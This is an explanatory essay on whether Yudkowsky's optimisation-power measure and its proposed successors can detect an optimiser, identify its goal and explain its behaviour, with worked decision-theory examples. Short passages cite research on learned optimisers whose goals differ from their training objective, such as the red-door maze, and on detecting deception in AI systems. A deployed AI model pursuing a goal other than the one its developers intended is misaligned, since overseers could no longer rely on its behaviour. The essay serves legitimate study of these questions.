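# Whether optimisation power can identify an agent's goals and explain its behaviour

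## What does it mean to say that an agent is optimising for a goal?

Optimisation power measures how unlikely an outcome as good as the one reached would be if nothing were working towards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Optimization* (2008) as a way to quantify the power of "a mind or mindlike process". His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would drive, so a working car is strong evidence that some process steered them into place.

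The idea belongs to agent foundations, a branch of theoretical research that tries to define agents, goals and beliefs precisely. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group in the field, hopes for methods to calculate how strongly a system is optimising and what its target is. The group acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Most of the terms such a definition would need come from decision theory and can be introduced with an example of an ordinary choice.

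### Outcomes, goals and beliefs

Suppose Ruth has to catch a train and can take either of two roads to the station. The motorway is fast when clear but very slow when jammed, while the back road takes the same moderate time every day. She might arrive with time for a coffee, arrive with a minute to spare, or miss the train. These are possible outcomes, which are states of the world, or whole histories of it, that her actions can lead to. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A ranking like this, which doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, is called a preference ordering.

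The ordering does not tell her which road to take, because the motorway might bring her either the best outcome or the worst and the back road guarantees the one in between. She also needs beliefs, meaning probabilities for the ways the world may be and for what her actions would bring about. And she needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that does say how much better one is than another. Suppose she puts the chance of a jam at 30%, and values the coffee at 10, the narrow arrival at 8 and the missed train at 0. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

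EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

| | Motorway clear (70%) | Motorway jammed (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | coffee: 10 | missed train: 0 | 7 |
| Take the back road | a minute to spare: 8 | a minute to spare: 8 | 8 |

Ruth takes the back road. Her neighbour Tom ranks the outcomes in the same order and has the same beliefs, but he hates arriving with little time to spare and values the narrow arrival at only 4, so he takes the motorway. Two utility functions can rank the outcomes identically and still recommend opposite acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker and an umbrella. But adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes a choice. If Ruth doubles all her utilities and adds 5, the back road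 still wins, by 21 to 19.

The standard reason to suppose that an agent has a utility function is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states for a general mathematical audience. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, and does not abruptly reverse a preference when the probabilities shift very slightly. Suppose also that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries as the agent does, and it is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant.

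The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet the conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. It doesn't show whether the agent stores any utilities, and real agents need not meet the conditions. Levine gives one reason to expect that they approximately do. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money, so competition may eliminate such agents. He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any real agent has.

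A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. Ruth's might be to take the back road unless the radio reports a clear motorway. Her policy also covers situations that never arise, so someone who watches her for a month sees only part of it.

Suppose Ruth keeps the same utilities but now puts the chance of a jam at 10%. The motorway is then worth 9 to her and the back road still 8, so she takes the motorway, as Tom does. An observer would see them make the same choice, though Tom makes it because he dislikes arriving with little time to spare and Ruth because she thinks a jam is unlikely. Levine gives a more troubling example, in which a delivery drone sets a pizza down in highway traffic. The drone's goal may be friendly, but its map labels the highway as the customer's address.

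### Optimisers and agents

In the broad sense, an optimiser is any process that moves the world up an ordering, whether or not it has beliefs and weighs risks as Ruth does. Yudkowsky preferred the phrase "optimization process" partly because he wanted to include natural selection. Mutations arise at random, some of their carriers die before breeding, and the variants carried by the rest spread. The population moves up an ordering by reproductive success without any forecasting. This does not always happen. Variant A may displace B, which displaces C, which displaces A again. Yudkowsky declines to call that cycle optimisation because no consistent ordering fits it.

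Gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks, repeatedly computes the slope of some measure of error and takes a small step downhill. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses it to find the square root of two by minimising (*x*² − 2)², starting from a guess of 1. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is working, the next steps pull it back towards 1.414. Flint takes this recovery from disturbance as the mark of optimisation, so he also counts a ball settling at the bottom of a valley and a tree growing upwards as optimising. The ball recovers from very few disturbances, however. A barrier on the slope stops it for good, whereas a capable robot with the job of getting the ball down would lift it over.

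The word "preference" can mislead in such cases because, as *Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, points out, a system may move up an ordering even if nothing in it finds the higher states better. Some researchers avoid this problem by using "optimiser" more narrowly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve it for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser under this definition because its designer did the searching. Under this definition, behaviour alone no longer settles whether something is an optimiser.

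Alex Altair of Dovetail, commenting on Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), distinguished agents from optimisers in general. He argued that optimisation needs only an ordering of states, whereas an agent knows that its actions have uncertain results and must choose between gambles. For example, if five states are ranked A < B < C < D < E, an agent in C might have to choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising E to 5 makes the riskier gamble better, while lowering A to −1 instead makes it worse. On Altair's account, gradient descent never faces this problem because it just steps in the direction that lowers the loss, and natural selection doesn't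 face it either.

The replies in the same discussion were sceptical. One commenter saw no need to rank the gambles, since an agent only has to produce some action and could, for instance, average the two distributions and sample from the result. Another objected that everything has a utility function if trivial ones count, so having one doesn't distinguish one thing from another. A third brought up a definition of agents as systems "moved by reasons", roughly those that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Gradient descent might well qualify under that definition. A commenter also suggested inferring utilities from how often a ball ends up in different holes, such as twice as often in a large hole as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, but acknowledged that measuring the ball's optimisation against its own typical behaviour is close to circular.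 Altair allowed that someone might find a way to describe gradient descent as calculating an expected utility.

These objections seem to defeat the idea that having a utility function is what makes something an agent. But an observer can still describe how far gradient descent has got using only an ordering, whereas predicting which road Ruth will take also requires knowing her utilities and beliefs. So it is reasonable to call something an agent when it is an optimiser that chooses actions and it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and any measure built on an ordering alone will register both agents and rolling balls.

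### Detecting, identifying and explaining

To say that Ruth is optimising for catching her train is to make three claims. Some process is pushing outcomes up an ordering, that ordering ranks catching the train above missing it, and this goal explains what she does, so that she takes the back road because of it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between whether an artificial system has goals, what those goals are, and how they affect its behaviour. Detecting optimisation, identifying the goal and explaining behaviour by that goal require different evidence, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

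We can sometimes tell that something has been optimised without being able to identify the optimiser's goal. Yudkowsky imagines explorers who find alien machinery in space, containing flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures while carrying enormous currents. Such cables would not arise by chance, and they are a superb solution to the problem of moving electricity, so the explorers can infer that something optimised them, and did so very well. But they can't tell what the aliens wanted the electricity for, because moving electricity serves almost any purpose. Aims that help with nearly every final goal, such as acquiring energy, are called convergent instrumental goals.

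We can identify a household thermostat's goal without explaining its behaviour. The dial sets the temperature at which the room settles, say 20 degrees. If we assume the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, we will predict its behaviour correctly all winter. Levine proposes a test in which the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops below 20, the air conditioner comes on, the room gets colder, and the air conditioner stays on. To keep the room at 20 degrees after such rewirings, a device would need some model of what its output does. The thermostat has only a switch that closes below a threshold, and the goal accurately summarises what that switch achieves when a heater is attached.

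Someone might reply that the rewiring also refutes the identification of the goal, and that the thermostat never had that goal. This is a reasonable way to use the term, but it makes "pursues this goal" a claim about what would happen under changes that nobody has made. Observing the thermostat for a winter is then not enough to establish that it pursues the goal.

It is easy to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can say a bottle cap's objective is to do exactly what a bottle cap does. The cap achieves this perfectly in every situation, but knowing this is useless. Dovetail lists the general problem among its difficult cases, because whatever happens, one can claim that the result was the target. The group doubts that this seriously threatens a definition of optimisation, but accepts that a good definition has to deal with it.

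### Goals that nobody wrote

We can learn a thermostat's goal by reading its dial, and a person's by asking them. Neither method is dependable for the systems that concern AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Programmers choose a training objective, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters until it scores well. The system itself may optimise for that objective, for something else, or for nothing. Hubinger and colleagues based their analysis on this distinction between what a system is trained to do and what it optimises for. They imagine an agent trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the door or for a red object.

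Their other illustration is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. They present this only as an evocative analogy. There is separate evidence that a system's goal can differ from its training objective. Citing experiments on trained agents, Levine reports that a system trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when circumstances differ from those of training. He adds that a theory able to predict the goal from the training process would be an important advance.

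Without such a theory, people have to infer the goal from the system. With animals they start from a good guess, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers still dispute what drives language models, if anything does, so they are often unsure of both the models' goals and their beliefs. The models' own statements are of limited help, since it is easy to find a model contradicting itself. Arghal and colleagues find no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They also warn that an agent that fails at a task may be pursuing the goal sensibly but with mistaken beliefs about its surroundings, like the drone with the bad map.

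Measuring optimisation power requires comparatively little: an outcome, an ordering of possible outcomes, and an estimate of what would have happened without an optimiser. Are these enough to show that an agent is optimising and what it is optimising for, and would knowing this explain its behaviour?

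## How is optimisation power measured?

Yudkowsky turned his idea into a formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The estimate of what would have happened without an optimiser takes the form of a baseline distribution, which gives each possible outcome a probability. Take the outcome *x* that actually came about, and add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good. The optimisation power of *x* is the negative logarithm of that total:

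OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*).

The logarithm is base two, so the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the baseline probability of doing as well. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because many of the probabilities are far smaller than one in a million. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

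Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the baseline makes them equally likely. Two of them are at least as good as the second best, so the probability of doing that well is a quarter, and the second best scores 2 bits. The table gives the other scores, as well as some utilities, which can't be worked out from the ordering alone.

| Outcome | Utility | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Optimisation power |
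|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second | 10 | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Third | 6 | 3/8 | 1.42 bits |
| Fourth | 5 | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Fifth | 4 | 5/8 | 0.68 bits |
| Sixth | 2 | 6/8 | 0.42 bits |
| Seventh | 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| Worst | 0 | 8/8 | 0 bits |

The score depends on what the agent cares about as well as on physics. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in one position and destroys it in the other, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the saving position scores one bit. By the second law of thermodynamics, doing this must release at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, so the universe becomes no more orderly. The action still scores one bit because nobody cares what happens to the photon. Yudkowsky argues that if we cared about waste heat as much as about the things we try to change, the second law would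 make optimisation impossible.

### From outcomes to actions

An action can lead to several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimisation power of an action as the average score of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes them. (Assume for now that everyone agrees on these probabilities.)

Suppose an agent must choose between the second-best outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. The certain outcome scores 2 bits, and the coin toss scores half of 3 plus half of 0, which is 1.5 bits. But with the utilities in the table, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50, against 10 for the certain outcome, so the agent would toss the coin. Its optimisation power would then be lower than if it had taken the option it values less.

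This happens because averaging treats the bits as if they were utilities. An agent trying to maximise its expected optimisation power would act as if the eight outcomes were worth 3, 2, 1.42 and so on down to 0, and those numbers come from the baseline, not from anything the agent wants. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes a related argument. An ordering of outcomes is not enough to rank gambles, so comparing agents that achieve different mixtures of outcomes requires numbers, and using the bits as those numbers turns the comparison into ordinary reward maximisation. The post doubts that a purely ordinal notion of optimisation is much use, because most environments are unpredictable in practice. Altair could reply that only agents face gambles, but then the measure does not cover the cases in which people most want to talk about goals.

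Averaging also gives a positive score when the agent does nothing. If one of the eight outcomes occurs at random, the average score is about 1.09 bits. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, it rises to about 1.44 bits. An action with an expected score of one bit may therefore involve no optimisation.

Yudkowsky suggested a different measure for actions. If we know the agent's utility function and the probable consequences of each plan, we can rank the plans by expected utility and calculate what share of all possible plans do at least as well as the one chosen. This ranks the coin toss above the certain second best, as it should. But it requires a baseline over plans, and there is no obvious way to count them. If we add a thousand foolish plans to the list, every sensible plan scores more bits.

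A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring how rare the action's expected utility would be among the utilities of the baseline outcomes. If those utilities follow a normal distribution and the action raises the expectation by one standard deviation, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is about 0.158, which gives 2.65 bits. Someone replied that this was the same as Yudkowsky's measure, and the commenter agreed, but may have conceded too quickly. Only the best of the eight outcomes is worth 50 or more, so the coin toss scores 3 bits, more than getting the second-best outcome for certain. However, getting the best outcome for certain also scores 3 bits, even though any agent with these utilities would prefer it to the coin toss.

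### Rarity, value and difficulty

Even when outcomes are certain, a score in bits measures how rare an outcome is, not how much better it is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) imagines an AI whose solution to a problem is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better, and concludes that such an AI is not one to fear. Commenters attributed the small improvement to the problem. If half of all possible solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to secure nearly all of it, and a hundred more bits will add almost nothing. That seems right, but it means we can't tell from a score how much an agent has improved anything unless we also know how value is spread over the outcomes.

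The score also doesn't show how sophisticated the agent is. Another commenter compares two tasks. One is subtraction, or finding the number that must be added to *x* to make *z*. The other is finding an assignment of "true" and "false" that makes a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. A pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a program that could solve the logical problem quickly, though that program would be one of the most powerful pieces of software ever written.

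One critic also complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would get the maximum score. The reply was that the formula uses the outcome achieved, and an exhaustive search that runs out of time achieves nothing. The critic pointed out that ten minutes of search would then score differently from ten years of search. Both were right, so a score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

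### Making the measure sensitive to utilities

MacDermott and a collaborator looked for a version that accounts for how good the outcomes are. They thought reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the score must not depend on them.

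Their first attempt measures each utility from the worst outcome. Yudkowsky's formula takes the share of baseline probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as *x*. The new one takes the share of baseline expected utility, in excess of the worst outcome's utility:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ (Σ *p*(*y*)(U(*y*) − U(worst)) over outcomes *y* at least as good as *x* ÷ the same sum over all outcomes),

where *p* is the baseline distribution. Take four equally likely outcomes with utilities of 100, 60, 40 and 0. These add up to 200, of which the best outcome contributes half, so it scores one bit. The second best scores log₂(200/160), or 0.32 bits. Doubling the utilities or adding 5 to them leaves both scores alone.

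Adding a fifth outcome with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero should make no difference, because it can't happen. But every utility is now measured from minus a million, and the four real outcomes are almost equally far above that. The best one's share falls from a half to almost exactly a quarter, and its score rises from 1 bit to 2. The second best's score rises from 0.32 bits to 1. The scores move up towards Yudkowsky's original ones because the differences between the real utilities, which the formula was supposed to take into account, become negligible and only the probabilities are left. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the formula for this kind of sensitivity, though it describes the effect as pushing optimisation power arbitrarily low, whereas the formula as given raises the scores.

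The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the worst adds nothing to the sum, so the best and second best together make up the whole sum. The second best therefore scores zero bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst.

A commenter suggested measuring utilities from the status quo instead, so that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than someone who had $1,000,000 and did nothing. But if the status quo means the baseline's expected utility, gains and losses relative to it cancel out, and the formula divides by zero.

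### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, gets from utilities to bits by another route. It relies on a standard result of information theory. Suppose we want to record which outcome occurred using as few binary digits as possible on average. We should give short codewords to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, and ideally an outcome of probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits. Wentworth constructs such a code from a utility function. In base two, it starts by giving every outcome a notional probability

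Q(*x*) = 2^U(*x*) ÷ Z,

where Z is the total of 2^U over all the outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. These are not anyone's beliefs. They are high for outcomes that the agent likes. The codeword for *x* then has length

−log₂ Q(*x*) = log₂ Z − U(*x*).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the expected description by exactly one bit. Maximising expected utility therefore means minimising the expected length of the world's description in this code. If the agent wants a house, states with a finished house have shorter descriptions than states with piles of timber, so building the house shortens the description.

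Wentworth splits the expected length into two parts. One is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution to Q. For two distributions *p* and *r*, this divergence is

D(*p* ‖ *r*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*) ÷ *r*(*x*)),

which is zero when they are the same and grows as *r* gives less probability to things that happen often under *p*. Where an agent cannot reduce the entropy, all it can do is to make the distribution of outcomes look more like Q.

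Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that some utility functions, such as one that counts paperclips, have no upper limit, whereas no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that in such cases every description is infinitely long, but the differences in length between outcomes remain finite, and the argument depends only on these differences.

The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a scale for optimisation. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and 0. Then Z is 4, the notional probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the codewords have lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits. Securing the best outcome instead of one of the others saves one bit. Writing the same preferences as 2, 0 and 0 increases the saving to two bits, and writing them as 100, 0 and 0 increases it to a hundred. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the "bits" here are just units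 of expected utility, which are arbitrary.

A commenter called localdeity objected to the slogan that optimising means compressing the world. If an agent hates a random quarter of 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and likes the rest equally, it gets everything it wants by steering the world into any state it likes. Yet singling out one of those states still takes 99.58 bits, only 0.42 fewer than singling out one of all 2¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 0.42 bits, which is −log₂(3/4), so an agent that is easy to please can't score highly on it.

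### The impossibility result

In a sequel later in 2023, MacDermott and his collaborator stopped proposing formulas and asked which conditions a good one would have to meet. They wanted a function OP(*p*, *q*, U) of the baseline distribution *p*, the distribution *q* that results from an action, and a utility function U. Their conditions, with their names for them, are:

- Continuity: small changes in *p*, *q* or U produce only small changes in the score.
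- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying U by a positive number makes no difference.
- Invariance under translation: adding a constant to U makes no difference.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: if *q* and *p* have the same expected utility, the score is zero.
- Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
- Convex-linearity: an action that leads to *q*₁ with probability λ and to *q*₂ otherwise scores λ times the score of *q*₁ plus (1 − λ) times the score of *q*₂.
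- Interesting and not weird: the measure should tell us something that we couldn't easily see from expected utility, and should not be brittle in the way that the worst-outcome formula is.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, satisfies both invariance conditions and convex-linearity. It fails strict monotonicity, as the coin toss shows, and it fails the zero condition because doing nothing scores 1.09 bits. It also isn't continuous. If the second-best outcome's utility rises gradually from 10 to 100, the best outcome scores 3 bits until the two are equal, then drops to 2. An older proposal by Altair, from 2012, amounts to dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The eight outcomes have an average utility of 16, so the coin toss gains 34 and scores 34/16, or about 2.1. Adding 84 to every utility changes the score for the same coin toss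 to 34/100, which violates invariance under translation.

The proof shows that the first six conditions leave almost no choice about the formula.

1. Any distribution *q* is a mixture of certainties, in which each outcome *x* has the weight *q*(*x*). By convex-linearity, the score of *q* must therefore be Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the score for bringing about *x* with certainty.
2. By the invariance conditions, *f* stays the same when we change the unit or the zero point of U. So for a given baseline, *f* depends only on the preferences that U represents. And because it gives each outcome a number, *f* is itself a utility function.
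3. By strict monotonicity, ranking distributions by the expected value of *f* gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, *f* must then equal *k*U + *c* for some positive *k* and some constant *c*.
4. Consider an action that changes nothing, so that *q* = *p*. Its score must be zero, which forces *c* to equal −*k* times the baseline's expected utility.

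What remains is

OP(*p*, *q*, U) = *k* × (expected utility under *q* − expected utility under *p*).

Only the unit *k* is not yet fixed. It can depend on the baseline and the agent's preferences, and it must shrink when the utilities grow, but it doesn't affect the ratios between the results for the eight outcomes. A random draw is worth 16 on average, so the best outcome scores 84*k* and the coin toss 34*k*. The second-best outcome is worth only 10, so it scores −6*k*, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gave it 2 bits.

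MacDermott and his collaborator did not find this interesting, since it is just expected utility in different units. Their conclusion is that a measure satisfying the first six conditions will probably fail the seventh. Because "interesting" has no formal definition, they present this as moderately strong evidence and leave open that a clever choice of *k* might reveal something new. (Even the first six need a small exception, for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking a utility function towards zero never changes its score, but the score must be zero once all the utilities are equal, so continuity fails at that point.)

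Some commenters on the earlier post had in effect already proposed values of *k*. One suggested counting how many standard deviations of baseline utility an action gains, instead of using bits. By that measure the coin toss scores about 1.07 and the second best −0.19. Impossible outcomes don't affect the score, but it is undefined if the baseline is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero. The same commenter suggested dividing the gain by the largest gain available, so that the best outcome scores 1 and the coin toss 0.40. These measures seem serviceable for comparing agents that share a utility function and a baseline, but they don't do anything that expected utility could not do.

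One reader questioned the conditions with the example of someone who wants to maximise their income, and could either take a menial job or rob a stranger at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, but getting away with robbery might be much harder. MacDermott's side replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. They disagree about what "optimisation" should mean, because Yudkowsky's bits were meant to measure how hard a result would be to get by accident, while the conditions require a measure of how much the agent has gained.

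### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other formal conditions. It starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the distribution of outcomes from the baseline, regardless of whether the change is good. The optimisation power of an action is then the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to achieve at least the same expected utility. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of disturbance, this is

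OP⁺ = the minimum of D(*p* ‖ *r*) over all distributions *r* with at least the expected utility of *q*.

If an agent changes the world drastically for a small improvement, its score counts only the smallest disturbance that could have produced that improvement. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would turn *q* into something as good as the baseline.

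For the coin toss, the smallest change in probabilities that gives an expected utility of 50 raises the best outcome from 12.5% to about 48% and lowers all the others. That takes about 0.41 bits. Getting the second-best outcome for certain scores about −0.10 bits. The measure therefore matches the agent's preferences and has a sensible zero, and its unit doesn't depend on how we write the utilities.

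Under the proposed measure, we can no longer assign an optimisation power to each outcome and average these to get the action's. In Yudkowsky's switch example, the baseline chance of saving the world is 1/2. An action that raises it to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent tosses a coin to decide between them, the overall chance is 5/8, which scores 0.05 bits, about half the average of the two scores. MacDermott and his collaborator compare this limitation to having a concept of entropy without a concept of information, and think it matters only to people who wanted the analogy with information theory.

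More oddly, raising the chance of saving the world to 99% scores 2.3 bits, but raising it to 100% scores infinitely many, because the divergence is infinite whenever *r* rules out something that *p* allows. Yudkowsky's formula gives one bit for reaching 100%. The divergence in the opposite direction, D(*r* ‖ *p*), would give the same score, and 3 bits for securing the best of the eight outcomes. The proposal allows for other measures of disturbance, so this is probably a reason to choose a different one rather than abandon the idea.

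### The choice of baseline

Each of these measures needs a baseline distribution. The simplest form of Yudkowsky's measure treats all outcomes as equally likely, which can give badly misleading scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics continue to hold in one and break in different ways in a vast number of others. Anyone who prefers the laws to hold would then score an enormous number of bits by doing nothing. The commenter concludes that the baseline has to reflect what would have happened anyway.

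*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests measuring agents against a reference agent, such as one that never interferes. We put the reference agent in the environment, see how often each outcome occurs, and compare other agents with it. We also have to decide when to measure the outcome. Scoring each agent by the best state it ever reaches favours agents that hit a peak once and then let everything collapse, while scoring by the worst state favours agents that prevent decline. Altair thinks only the later state counts, since anything valuable about the past will have left some trace in it, for instance in the agent's memory.

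The baseline can also include some intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that people do this without thinking. A solution that is obvious to humans seems probable to them, so they give it little credit, even if no chimpanzee could find it. He thinks this is partly why people say that there has been no progress in AI. The choice of baseline also affects what counts as one achievement. Writing the chess program Deep Blue was a single achievement for its programmers, but against a baseline of random moves the program gains new bits in every game. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that, since a program can now provably play perfect checkers, someone could argue that playing checkers takes no optimisation power, because the program solves it as mechanically as water runs downhill. He took this as a reason to keep impressiveness separate from optimisation power.

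Another objection involves an agent with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but Yudkowsky's measure gives vastly more bits for the first. The commenter who raised this adds that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score seems to reflect the agent's surroundings as much as its abilities. Robin Hanson had made a similar point under Yudkowsky's original post, asking what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the raw number of bits.

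The buttons are less of a problem if we include them in the baseline and assume that something presses one at random. The best world then has a probability of one half, so pressing the right button scores one bit, and we credit the remaining bits to whoever built the buttons. But to set this baseline, we had to know that the buttons were there and what a random presser would do. The commenter anticipated this reply and claimed that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem", because it requires us to know already which things are hard.

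Garrett Baker raised a more basic worry in the same discussion. If the measure depends on how surprising the result is, then learning how an agent works should make its results less surprising and so less optimised. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm and knew exactly where it would end up would have to say that it was not optimising, and someone with full knowledge would have to say the same of everything.

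This is mistaken about which probabilities go into the formula. In one reply's example, a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, which gives a score of 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change the score, because the score depends on the probability that the room would have been tidy without the robot. The score rises as we become more sure that the room would have stayed untidy, and if we are certain, the probability is zero and the score is infinite. Full knowledge does therefore cause a problem, because every improvement over a fully predictable baseline gets the same infinite score, however small or large it is.

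The sceptics then asked how someone who knows everything could make sense of supposing that the world had gone differently. The reply was that we can run an experiment instead of imagining other worlds. We set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then set it up the same way and record what happens without the robot. If we repeat this with many different messes, the frequencies of the outcomes give a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, although we still have to choose the messes.

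Altair answered Baker by distinguishing the measure of optimisation from its definition. On his view, optimisation is the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's formula measures how much has occurred. Similarly, objects have lengths, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has a length. This answers the objection that knowledge abolishes optimisation, since a state can move up an ordering whatever anyone knows or expects. But the number of bits still depends on the baseline. Baker's side responded that a table has the same length whatever we compare it with, whereas optimisation power seems to be partly a property of our model of the world.

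The experiment also requires us to know what to take out of the room, which is easy with a robot. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a container in which two gases start on opposite sides and gradually mix. If we rank the states by entropy, the system moves steadily up the ordering and meets Altair's definition. But no part of it is doing the optimising, so there is nothing to remove and no natural way to say what would have happened without the optimiser.

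## When is behaviour evidence of an optimiser and its goal?

The measures described so far all start from a known ordering or utility function. An observer usually has to infer it, and it is easy to find one that ranks any given result highly. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. There are 2³⁰ possible strings, so the chance of getting that one was less than one in a billion. A mind that wanted exactly this string would score 30 bits, so an observer needs some way to tell whether any mind did want it.

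Any string would score 30 bits under a preference ordering that ranks it above all others. A high score is therefore not evidence of an optimiser or its goal if we choose the ordering after seeing the string.

### Paying for the hypothesis

Yudkowsky's answer is a form of Occam's razor called minimum message length. Imagine sending someone a record of events in as few bits as possible. You could begin by telling them that there is an optimiser, what it wants and how powerful it is. They then know which outcomes to expect, so the rest of the record can be shorter. But this description also takes up bits, so it is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length.

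Positing an optimiser doesn't shorten the description of the coin flips. Naming the string as the optimiser's target takes 30 bits, the same as reporting the flips, and saying that an optimiser exists takes additional bits.

Suppose instead that a machine produces one of 1,024 equally likely outcomes each time it runs, so reporting each result takes 10 bits. If it takes 20 bits to say that there is an optimiser and another 10 to name its target, the explanation takes 30 bits. If the machine always hits that target, you don't need to report the results, so each hit saves 10 bits. After *n* hits, the net saving is 10*n* − 30 bits. The full description is 20 bits longer after one hit, the same length after three, and 70 bits shorter after ten.

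These bits correspond to probabilities, as in Wentworth's code. Subtracting 20 bits for an optimiser gives it a prior probability of about one in a million. A net gain of 70 bits means the optimiser is now 2⁷⁰ times as probable as chance.

The message has to include the optimiser's power because real optimisers sometimes miss. Suppose the machine hits the target in nine runs out of ten, and the message includes this 90% hit rate. Each hit then takes 0.15 bits to report, and the miss takes 13.3 bits. The net gain falls from 70 bits to about 55, minus a few bits for stating the hit rate.

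Sometimes one outcome is enough evidence. A single Corolla gives far more than enough support for the hypothesis, because "it carries people along roads" is so short. The coin's string gives no such support, because it has no description much shorter than itself.

Yudkowsky compares this to running a business. The expenses are the evidence we use to establish that there is an optimiser and to infer its target and power. He counts as "epistemic profit" only what the hypothesis explains beyond that evidence, and preferably predicts in advance. In the example, the first three hits are expenses and the other seven are profit.

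### Rival descriptions

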